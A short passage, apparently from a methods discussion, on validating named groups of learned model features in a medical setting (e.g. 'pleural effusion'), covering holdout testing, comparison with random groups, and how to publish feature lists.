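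The main danger is that a large enough group of features can fit almost any name. If researchers keep adding features until the group covers every effusion in their data, some will match by accident. They should choose the group on one set of patients, test it on another, and compare it with random groups that are equally large and active. They also can't rely on names alone to form groups, because a feature wrongly named "low albumin" would be put in the wrong group.

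A group's name also leaves out detail. "Pleural effusion" is enough for someone checking whether a model detects fluid, but not for someone studying why it misses small effusions on the left. A published list could serve both readers by listing the narrower names of the group's features under the group's name, each with its test score and the number of runs in which it appeared.
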